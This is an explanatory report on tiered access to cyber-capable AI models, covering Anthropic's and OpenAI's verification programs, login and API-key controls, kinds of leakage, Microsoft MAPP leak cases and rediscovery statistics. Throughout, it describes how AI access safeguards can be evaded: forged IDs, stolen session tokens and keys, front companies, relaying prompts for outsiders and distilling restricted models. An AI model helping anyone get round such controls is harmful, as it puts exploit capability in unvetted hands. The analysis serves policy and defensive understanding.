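# Technical and contractual safeguards against leakage from tiered AI model access

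## How tiered access programs work

In tiered access, an AI developer gives verified users a more capable or less restricted model than it gives the public, in graded levels. Two American developers run such programs for cybersecurity. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), and OpenAI's is Daybreak. A person or organization that the developer has checked and approved can get help with work that its public products refuse, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a system that the user has permission to test.

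Tiered access works only if vetted users keep what they get to themselves. A vetted user might share a login, pass on exploit code or tell someone where a flaw is. Developers try to limit such leakage with identity checks, usage logs, contracts and the threat of withdrawing access.

### Why developers hold capabilities back

In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic reported that it had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Mythos Preview also developed many of the related exploits without human steering. Defenders can use such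 a model to find and patch flaws before anyone exploits them, but attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic expected other models to reach the same level before long and wanted to give defenders a head start.

A developer that releases a model to everyone, instead of tiering access, has to block harmful requests that often look like harmless ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch them or to attack someone who runs the same software. To prevent attacks, developers train public models to refuse plainly malicious requests and run classifiers, separate programs that scan traffic for signs of an attack. For GPT-5.3-Codex, classifiers sent high-risk traffic to a weaker model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Both safeguards also affect honest defenders, many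 of whom were facing high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test that shows how much each layer of safeguards blocks. The test used requests for exploit chains, login bypasses, privilege escalation and similar advanced work. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer screening removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For this kind of request, then, nearly all refusals come from the model itself, and removing the outer screening unlocks very little. The figures come only from OpenAI. They cover the riskiest security work, so they do not show how much removing the outer screening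 helps with everyday work such as malware analysis.

Because developers cannot reliably tell which requests are safe, they restrict who can use each model. Anthropic now releases its strongest models in pairs, with a public version named Fable and a version named Mythos that only approved partners can use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three such pairs, and the two models in each pair were designated on the same day. The public Fable 5.1 may still look for vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

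### From structured access to CVP and Daybreak

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which predates the programs, argues that a developer need not choose between publishing an AI model and keeping it secret, but can give people limited use of it as a tool. This requires two types of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, while modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, block people who break the rules, offer different tiers to different users and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The paper's main example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed over the internet without holding a copy.

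Shevlane preferred lending access to a model over selectively sharing information about it for three reasons: no amount of technical know-how enables only good uses, the giver cannot take it back, and recipients can easily pass it on. He was writing about details of the model itself, but the same reasons apply to what a cyber model produces, because an exploit is also know-how. Once an exploit reaches the user's computer, the developer cannot recall it or see where it goes. Most of the difficulty with vetted users arises because structured access lets the developer keep control of the model but not of its output.

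OpenAI opened its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, on February 5, 2026, as a pilot with identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route to more permissive models. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7 and gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. A week later, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic thought its model too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI saw similar risks but tried to spread its tools among defenders.

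By June both companies were pursuing selective access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new center of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. Shevlane had foreseen this complaint and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. In April OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria, arguing that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Neither is fully in place. Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest tier together with the US government, but OpenAI still judges Daybreak applicants partly on a largely subjective criterion, their ability to strengthen cybersecurity at large.

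OpenAI introduced Daybreak's two tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10. Anthropic moved in the same direction. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company put Mythos 5 into its product Claude Security and announced plans to widen CVP. On October 6, Anthropic replaced CVP's single level of access with three and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest. In six months, access to Mythos-class models had expanded from about fifty hand-picked organizations to a program in which an independent bug hunter with a paid subscription can apply, which benefits more defenders but requires Anthropic to trust many more people.

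### The present tiers

The table lists the tiers as the two companies described them in late 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and a red team is a group that does this.

| Tier | What approval unlocks | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| CVP Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
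| CVP Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, development of offensive tools and exploits | Organizations |
| CVP Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques | Organizations |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, for code review, malware analysis, incident response and patch validation | Organizations and individuals |
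| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, plus the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber | Organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's newer specialized cyber model | Daybreak Red organizations, with separate approval |

Under the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, every tier gets the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic loosens the cyber safeguards from one tier to the next. OpenAI changes the model as well as the safeguards. It also limits Blue users' access to its newest general models. GPT-6 Sol refuses less for a Blue user, GPT-6 Astra does so only if the user's organization also has Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra requires the user to have Red access.

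Both companies prohibit some uses at every access level. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states malicious intent. OpenAI bans work on systems that the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. OpenAI also forbids Daybreak users from reselling access or building it into anything that outsiders use. Anthropic limits CVP to an organization's own security work unless the organization gets further approval for each service or product it offers to customers.

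The same arrangement exists in biology. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to selected customers such as Amgen and Moderna in April 2026, while researchers were warning that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers: Discovery, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research, which gives access to stronger models for frontier biology after a further review. OpenAI monitors Research less strictly than Discovery. Customers in both tiers may use the model only for internal work and may not share credentials. Anthropic has set up its own biology program for Mythos 5.1 with the US government.

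### One request, from application to output

Suppose a bank's red team wants to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the bank's payment software, and applies for CVP Red Team Access. An administrator submits the application with the bank's legal name, address and registration number. The bank proves that it has a security program, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international security standard). It names the team and its lead, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and shows that the testers have recognized qualifications or published work. This identity check happens before anyone uses the model, and Anthropic also considers leakage at this stage. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, includes among its grounds for rejecting an organization the risks that someone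 diverts the capabilities elsewhere or that a third party compels the organization to give access.

The bank also attests that it uses phishing-resistant logins and devices under its control, limits outbound network traffic, and runs background checks on staff. Anthropic relies on the bank's word for most of these measures. It can enforce a few technically, because a workspace (a separate area within the customer's account) stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements.

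After approval, the bank's administrator must assign the access to a workspace or role before anyone can use it. The administrator may add only people from the team named in the application, up to a fixed number of seats. Daybreak users must also turn on the reduced refusals for each request, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must come from an approved internet address.

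When an analyst asks for a working exploit, classifiers adjusted to the analyst's tier let the request through and the model writes the code, though Anthropic warns that the classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake. By default, Anthropic keeps the prompt and the answer for at least 30 days, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Automated systems scan the stored records, and Anthropic's staff can review what those systems flag.

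Once the exploit is on the analyst's screen, Anthropic has no further technical control over it. The bank's own network limits may still make it harder to send the file out. Anthropic still has the terms the bank accepted, the stored record of the request, and the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. If a security firm works for clients under what Anthropic calls a managed service approval, it may give them only finished work that its staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. This rule keeps raw exploit code from clients only if the firm follows it.

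### Prevention, deterrence and attribution

Safeguards can prevent leaks, deter them or attribute them. Prevention makes a leak impossible or harder to carry out. Deterrence makes people who could leak unwilling to do so, usually because they expect the developer or a court to find out and punish them. Attribution identifies which customer, account or person a leak came from after it has happened.

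A measure can do one of these and fail at the rest. Suppose a developer hides a different watermark in the model's outputs for each customer and tells nobody. If the bank's analyst sends the exploit to a friend, the watermark does not stop the message, and it cannot deter the analyst, who does not know it exists. If the file later surfaces with the watermark intact, the developer can trace it to the bank, though not yet to the analyst. Announcing the watermark would add some deterrence, but would also alert a careful leaker that there is something to remove.

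OpenAI's August announcement listed five safeguards on Daybreak: identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. Anthropic's terms for CVP contain the same five under other names. Identity checks and account security mainly prevent the wrong people from getting access. Use restrictions and attestations deter only people who fear the consequences of breaking them. Only monitoring helps much with attribution, and it covers only what passes through the developer's systems. None of the five safeguards tracks an output once the user has it.

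Per-customer watermarks and canary data (planted decoys that reveal a leak when someone uses or publishes them) would fill part of that gap. Neither Anthropic's published terms for CVP and its Covered Models nor OpenAI's for Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind mention them. The companies may still use them, since decoys work better when nobody expects them, and OpenAI said in August that it was preparing further security measures, of which it named only improved monitoring. But secret measures don't deter an analyst who is tempted to pass something on, because the analyst can weigh only the monitoring and penalties that the companies have made public.

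## What can leak: access, artifacts and knowledge

A vetted analyst who wants to help an outsider can leak access, artifacts or knowledge. In an access leak, someone the developer has not approved uses the restricted model through an approved account or environment. In an artifact leak, a concrete output, such as exploit code or a report, reaches someone not entitled to it. In a knowledge leak, someone passes on what they learned from an output, such as where a flaw lies, without sharing the output itself.

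An outsider gains most from leaked access, because he can request new exploits against new targets until the developer closes the account. Access also carries the greatest risk of detection, because every request passes through the developer's servers. A leaked exploit gives him one working attack, and a leaked fact gives him only a starting point, but the developer does not see either being passed on.

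### Hard cases

If the analyst pastes a working exploit into a chat with a friend outside the bank, that is clearly an artifact leak. The case is less clear if the friend dictates prompts and she types them in and sends back the answers. The friend never logs in to the account, so by definition each answer is a separate artifact leak, but he gets nearly everything a shared login would give him.

She might instead study the exploit, close the file and write her own program that attacks the same flaw in the same way. The friend again receives a working exploit, but it contains none of the model's text, so strictly she has leaked knowledge rather than an artifact. If she had only renamed the variables and moved some functions around, it would still be an artifact leak. There is no sharp line between the two, but a practical test is whether an examiner with both files could show that one came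 from the other.

Knowledge can leak through a single short remark, such as "look at the length check in that parser." A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data, and a missing length check can let an attacker send more data than the program has room for. The listener still has to find the error and write the exploit, but no longer has to search the rest of the program.

The hardest case is a vetted researcher who changes jobs. She leaks knowledge if she tells her new employer about an unpatched flaw that the model found. But if months of reading the model's work have made her better at spotting such flaws, that is ordinary professional experience, and a rule against using it would keep her from working. A new technique that works on many programs falls between these two, and she may not remember which of her ideas came from the model.

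All of these cases also depend on who is entitled to know. The bank's red team has to tell the bank's programmers about a flaw so they can fix it. If the flaw is in another company's software, the team should tell that company too. Passing on knowledge is much of what defenders do, so an AI developer cannot simply forbid it.

### Why a hint leaves so little evidence

An investigator who recovers the original exploit can compare it line by line with the developer's records, if the developer still has them. The investigator can also look for a hidden mark that identifies the customer. A mark made of ten independent either-or choices has 1,024 possible combinations, enough to tell 1,000 customers apart. A long program has plenty of places for these choices, such as variable names or the order of functions.

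Rewriting the program by hand destroys those details. The investigator may still recognize an unusual sequence of steps, but another programmer could have arrived at the same sequence. Reducing the exploit to a remark removes the steps as well. An eight-word remark is too short to encode ten hidden choices, and the analyst picks the words herself. Only the fact about the length check remains, and it is the same for every customer and for anyone who finds the flaw without the model.

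### How often two parties find the same flaw

A suspect can therefore always claim that the outsider found the flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw, and their results differ widely.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it to the software's maker before the patch came out. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798) and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352).

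Ablon and Andy Bogart wrote the other study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They had data on 207 exploits and the underlying flaws from a private research group, which they treated as a stand-in for a government's hackers. They measured what share of the group's secret flaws became public because someone else discovered them. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.7% over a year. Over the full 14 years it was 40%.

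The gap arises partly because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. Bug hunters report whatever they find, while a group that builds exploits selects flaws for use in attacks. The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw reported by two parties, while Ablon and Bogart counted only privately held flaws that surfaced in public. Herr and colleagues accepted these reasons but still called the gap striking, especially over short periods. After three months, their rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, at least ten times RAND's.

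Both methods miss attackers who find a flaw and tell nobody, the group that matters most in a leak inquiry, so both figures probably underestimate how often some outsider already knows. The figures also depend on small decisions about counting. The original abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), put the rate at 15% to 20%. The revised paper gives a lower rate because many of the Chrome duplicates turned out to come from Google's own automated testing tool or from one person reporting twice.

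Even the low estimate makes it hard to accuse anyone of leaking. If a vetted user leaks 1% of the flaws she learns about within a year, a number chosen only for illustration, and outsiders independently find 5.7% of them, then a flaw that turns up in an attack is about six times as likely to have been found independently as leaked. At the 12.7% rate, it is about thirteen times as likely. An investigator needs further evidence to show that someone leaked the flaw, and there is rarely any if the leak was only a hint.

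Speed alone is weak evidence too. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Independence is also a matter of degree. Herr and colleagues note that anyone who followed two well-known bug hunters in early 2017 could have guessed that Microsoft's malware scanner was worth examining. The bug hunters had in effect given the public a hint much like the remark about the parser, without breaking any promise.

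AI has probably made rediscovery more common since 2017. Herr and colleagues count it as rediscovery when two parties find a flaw with the same tool, and they expect widely available tools to end up in attackers' hands. Language models are such tools, and two people who use the same model to examine the same code may well find the same flaw. More people are also searching. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, AI is helping researchers find more flaws than ever, and Microsoft paid 562 researchers in the latest year, up from 344. That growth doesn't measure rediscovery, and Microsoft had also widened the range of flaws it pays for. AI could lower the rediscovery rate for a while if models expose so many old flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one. The 2017 figures are a rough starting point for judging a suspected leak today.

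### Two suspected leaks at Microsoft

Microsoft has faced this problem for years in its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security vendors early details of flaws in its products. Microsoft started the program in 2008 because attackers were taking its patches apart to learn what they fixed, and antivirus makers were responding too slowly. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the program, wrote that shortly before each patch, partners get a technical write-up, step-by-step instructions for recognizing an attack, and a harmless proof-of-concept file that triggers the flaw. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement.

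In March 2012, Microsoft issued the patch MS12-020 for a critical flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer from another machine. Two days later, proof-of-concept code that could crash unpatched computers was circulating publicly. Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) said that details of the code appeared to match information the company had shared with partners in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

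Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, had stronger evidence. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure* reported that he found his own code inside the leaked program. He had sold his finding to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the software's maker, and it had told Microsoft in August 2011. Someone had compiled the leaked program that November, and it contained the text "MSRC11678", a reference to the Microsoft Security Response Center.

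Someone who found the flaw independently would not have produced that text, so the file must have come from Microsoft, a partner or someone who broke into one of them. Auriemma thought it had likely leaked during distribution to partners, though he also considered a Microsoft employee. None of the traces he described pointed to a particular partner. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had breached its agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program. Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or what the company had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders therefore could not verify the finding against DPTech.

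The evidence in 2025 was much thinner. That July, hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in attacks known as ToolShell. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and Beijing denied involvement. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on July 7. Microsoft released the patch on July 8.

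Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which had itself been a suspect in 2012, concluded from these dates that a MAPP member had most likely used the information to build the exploits. The dates do rule out one explanation that doesn't involve a leak, which is that attackers learned of the flaws by studying Microsoft's patch. They knew of the flaws on July 7, and Microsoft released the patch a day later.

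The attackers could still have found the flaws independently. A researcher had discovered the problem in May, so anyone examining the same code could have found it too. A program that sends out notices of many flaws every year should also expect a few to coincide with attacks by chance. The later attacks could also have come from people who studied Microsoft's July 8 patch, which was by then available to anyone. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reported that this patch had fixed the problem only partly and that Microsoft had to issue an emergency update for a variant on July 20.

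Claims Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories" and did not publish its findings. Microsoft accused no partner by name, but it changed what it sends to all members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China has had such a law since 2021, with a 48-hour deadline. These members now get a more general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, and only when the patch comes out.

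A file tied the 2012 leak to Microsoft or its partners, and Microsoft could remove one company. The public evidence for a leak in 2025 was based on timing, and Microsoft restricted a whole group, which may include companies that never leaked anything. If a partner did leak in 2025, it may have passed on only a description, which attackers then used to write their own exploits.

### Leakage in bulk

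In distillation, someone collects a stronger AI model's answers to a large number of prompts, then trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without its builder seeing how the stronger one works inside. Shevlane's reproduction controls are meant to prevent this kind of rebuilding.

Distillation fits poorly under either artifacts or knowledge. The collector wants the pattern across thousands of answers and could lose any one of them without noticing. A single answer might be a routine piece of malware analysis that would be little help to an attacker. The collector ends up with a model that can produce new exploits for programs that never appeared in those answers, rather than a particular fact such as the location of a flaw. The result is closer to an access leak that the developer cannot end by closing an account.

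Restricted models are an attractive source of training data because they answer requests that public models refuse. A dataset built from their answers would contain many examples of compliance and few refusals.

The collector must send many requests, so he leaves far more traces in the developer's records than the analyst does with her remark. But a bank that scans all its software also sends many requests, and nothing has leaked as long as the answers, and any model trained on them, stay with people entitled to use them. Once the new model is circulating, an investigator will probably not find any of the original answers in it word for word, though a watermark in the training data can sometimes leave a statistical trace.

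### Giving out descriptions or patches instead of exploits

A developer could also limit what can leak by having its model return a description of a flaw, or a patch for it, without the exploit code. Microsoft's 2025 change follows the same idea. A skilled recipient of a leaked description would still need time to turn it into an attack, and an unskilled one may never manage it.

The delay may be short. Over 70% of the exploits in Ablon's data took the private group a month or less to develop, even before AI could help with the work. A patch also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, which is why MAPP exists. The patch protects only the computers it is installed on, and many companies test patches for a while before installing them.

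Defenders often need a proof of concept or a working exploit, not just a description of the flaw. Van Horenbeeck explained that MAPP partners use the proof-of-concept file to test whether their products detect an attack, and that without such details vendors often had to guess which values trigger a flaw. For a software team with a long list of AI-generated bug reports, a working exploit is the quickest proof that a report is real. The team can also rerun the exploit after a repair to check that it no longer works. A description is often useless to a red team, because its job is to show that an attacker could get in.

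Withholding the exploit also makes a later leak harder to trace. A compile date and case number in a program file exposed the source of the 2012 leak. A partner that receives only a general description can pass it on in its own words, which nobody could trace to that partner.

Much of the protection in Microsoft's new rule probably comes from its timing. A partner that learns of a flaw on the day of the patch has no head start to leak. AI developers can rarely copy this, because their models often find flaws that have no patch yet. They can more easily match the output to each team's task. A team that only has to repair its own code could get a description, a patch and a simple test that crashes the program, while exploit code goes to the authorized testers who need it. CVP already distinguishes similarly between Defense Access and Red Team Access. This reduces the number of people who hold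 finished exploits, but everyone who receives a description still knows where to look for the flaw.

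## Verifying who the user is

Matching the output to each team's task works only if the developer knows who is on the team. "Identity verification" covers four separate questions: whether the person or company exists, whether it is trustworthy, whether the same party is logging in now, and who reads the output. A check that settles one question may not help with the others. For example, a passport can show that an applicant is a real person, but not that she is trustworthy.

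| Check | What it helps establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID and live selfie | The applicant is a real person who matches the document | Whether the person is honest |
| Business registration | The company exists in law | Who really controls it |
| Certifications, credits for found flaws, accreditations | The applicant does security work | Whether the applicant will keep the results private |
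| Background checks that the customer attests to | Staff had a clean record when the customer checked | What staff do afterwards, and whether the customer really checked |
| Phishing-resistant login | Whoever is logging in has the enrolled key | What that person does with the output |
| List of approved internet addresses | The request comes from the customer's network | Who on that network sent it |

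A login check cannot establish who reads a model's output. When an analyst at a bank signs in and asks for an exploit, the developer can confirm that the request came from her account, but it cannot tell whether a colleague is reading her screen or whether she later sends the file to a friend.

### Documents and business papers

An individual who applies for CVP needs a physical passport, driver's license or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Software compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) lists what Anthropic's general identity check rejects, including photocopies, screenshots, and digital or mobile IDs. These rules stop someone from simply uploading a stolen scan, but a skilled forgery or a manipulated camera feed is harder to catch.

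Neither company's program pages give error rates for these checks, so outsiders cannot tell how many forgeries get through. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 2,000 applicants use forged papers, and that a check catches 90% of forgeries but wrongly rejects 5% of genuine applicants. The check stops 18 forgers and misses two, but it also rejects 99 genuine applicants, about 85% of everyone it rejects. Making the check stricter to catch the last two forgers would probably turn away more genuine applicants.

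It is therefore important that applicants can get verification mistakes corrected. Anthropic lets rejected CVP applicants reapply after seven days. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff could not explain the result. That month it also removed some individual Blue users' access because of a technical issue in its verification process. OpenAI apologized and told affected users who received an email how to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

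OpenAI checks organizations through Persona, an identity-verification company that also handles Anthropic's ID checks. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the contact named in the application to complete a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then reviews whether the organization is suitable.

Anthropic asks a business for its registration number, but that number is often public, so the applicant must also show that they act for the company. Anthropic accepts an organization's application only from an owner or administrator of its account, and wants that account to use the company's email domain where possible. Customers who use Claude through a large cloud provider also run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. A business check verifies the organization but not the employees who will use the account. It doesn't reveal their nationality,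 for example, which matters if a government restricts access on that basis.

### Evidence of trustworthiness

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of security work. An established testing firm can show that it is a full member of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or holds a recognized testing accreditation. It can also point to a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalog of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check in a public registry and seldom accepts a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

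Public records are harder to fake than a PDF, but most of them show skill rather than trustworthiness, and a good attacker is also skilled. A credit for finding a flaw shows that someone reported it, but doesn't guarantee that they will keep the next one confidential.

A front company with real papers is the hardest fraud to detect at this stage. It can register legally, hire certified testers and do honest work for paying clients, so its stated purpose would be the only false part of its application. The evidence requirements still make this fraud slow and expensive, which discourages petty criminals more than well-funded governments. Genuine companies can also pose a risk. Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech from MAPP in 2012, although it was a network security vendor of the kind that MAPP served.

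Trust also depends on the applicant's staff, and Anthropic mostly relies on the customer's attestations about them. For instance, its list of required evidence for Red Team Access does not include the results of staff background checks. If the developer discovers that an attestation is false, it has a clear reason to remove the customer, but until then it can't tell from the attestation whether the company is careful.

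Passport, certification and background checks can't identify an applicant who is honest when she applies but takes a bribe two years later. Repeating the checks might reveal a new criminal record, but probably not a private payment or a threat against her family. Governments with much stricter vetting have had the same problem with cleared staff.

Anthropic does much less checking for Defense Access and aims to decide within two days. One applicant to the older single-level program wrote in an AppSec Santa newsletter (2026) that they had access within three hours. Quick approval is easier to justify if the tier unlocks less, and test results in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) suggest that Defense Access does. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multistage cyber operations. Without CVP, its safeguards blocked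 all 50 runs at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

Someone who gets Defense Access with forged documents would therefore still struggle to run a whole attack with this model. But the benchmark measures only complete operations, and Defense Access also covers vulnerability analysis. A forger could use the model to find a flaw and then write the exploit themselves.

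### How phishing-resistant login works

An approved applicant still has to prove at each login that she is the person who was approved. If she logs in with a password and a code sent by text message, an attacker can capture both by getting her to type them into a copy of the login page, then enter them on the real site before the code expires.

A phishing-resistant login replaces the shared secret with a pair of cryptographic keys. When a user enrolls, their security key or phone creates the pair, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to the site. The site uses the public key to check signatures made with the private key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so a thief who copies the site's database cannot use it to log in.

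At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The user's browser passes it to the security key together with the address of the site she is on. She touches the key or enters a PIN, and the key signs a message that covers both the challenge and the address. The site verifies the signature with her public key. Because the challenge is new each time, an attacker who recorded an earlier login cannot replay it.

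The fake page fails because the key pair is tied to the genuine site's address. The browser supplies the address itself, so the analyst cannot be tricked into typing the wrong one. On a copycat site, the security key has no matching key pair, so it produces no signature that the attacker could pass on.

The private key can be stored in software or on a separate piece of hardware. Many passkeys are stored in software and may sync between a person's devices. According to SecurityBrief US, credentials on a physical key are harder to copy or extract remotely than passwords.

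OpenAI required hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts from September 1, 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the login standard, members who don't comply fall back to default model access. When OpenAI first announced stronger logins for its most permissive cyber models, it let organizations instead attest that their single sign-on, the system employees use to log in to all their work tools, had phishing-resistant authentication. Organizations must now enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant login for the two higher CVP tiers, and requires it for Defense Access from December 15, 2026.

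These rules also burden honest users. OpenAI's stronger account protection turns off recovery by text message and email, because an attacker who could reset the login that way would not need the key. A user who loses every sign-in method and all her recovery keys may lose the account. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* adds the cost of buying, shipping and replacing the hardware keys, and warns that they can interfere with automated work and emergency access.

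A stronger login protects only the moment of login. Afterwards the site usually gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every request, and malware on the user's computer can steal that token. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025) that criminals can hijack a machine that is already logging in. She also noted that the check OpenAI had just introduced verified an organization, not each of its users.

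### Why long-lived API keys undo the login

Much security work is automated. A program that scans the bank's code every night cannot touch a hardware key, so companies have traditionally given such programs an API key, a long string of characters that the program sends with each request. Anyone who has the string can use it. If the analyst's colleague pastes it into a public code repository, a stranger can send requests as the bank without logging in.

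Anthropic's *Authentication* describes an older type of key that belongs to a workspace and keeps working after its creator leaves the company. Newer keys belong to a named user or to a service account (an identity for a program) and stop working when the customer removes that user or account. An administrator can set a key to expire after as little as three hours or not at all.

A thief can use a stolen key that expires after seven days for at most a week. That is long enough to request many exploits, and if the thief can read where the bank stores its keys, they can take the next key too.

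Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored key. The bank's cloud provider issues each program running on its machines a signed statement of identity. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the program presents this statement to Anthropic, which verifies it against rules the bank has set and returns a short-lived access token tied to a service account. The software fetches a new token before the old one expires. Anthropic warns that an attacker could still get in if the bank keeps a long-lived cloud password that can generate such statements. The method also identifies only the program, not the employee using it, so if ten analysts share one service account, the token alone won't show which of them asked for an exploit.

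With an IP allowlist, the developer accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered, such as those of a bank's office network, so a stolen key does not work from anywhere else. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Cyber, which by default accepts a project's API key only from a listed address. An allowlist does not stop misuse by someone already inside the network, such as an analyst who enters prompts for a friend.

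Anthropic is phasing out API keys in CVP. Defense Access permits keys that expire within seven days until December 15, 2026, and none after that. For the two higher tiers, the program's page gives two different rules. In the list of attestations, the customer attests to replacing API keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps for the Console, Anthropic's site for administrators, require keys to be disabled.

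The stricter rule almost certainly applies in the Console, where a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* fits this reading, because its advice on rejected credentials mentions only single sign-on sessions and federated tokens. Anthropic also announced in October that Defense Access would have until December 15 to stop using keys, a deadline that would be odd if the stricter tiers could keep using them. The seven-day line may be left over from an earlier rule or may cover access through cloud providers.

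### The privacy cost of collecting IDs

When Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, many users objected. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* reported that some called the requirement a dealbreaker and said they were canceling. Their concern is reasonable, because anyone who stores identity documents can lose them. In 2025, a breach at a vendor working for the chat service Discord exposed users' government IDs. Victims can change a stolen password, but not their face or date of birth. Security researchers have another reason to worry, because a list of people with access to powerful hacking tools would help anyone looking for someone to bribe or threaten.

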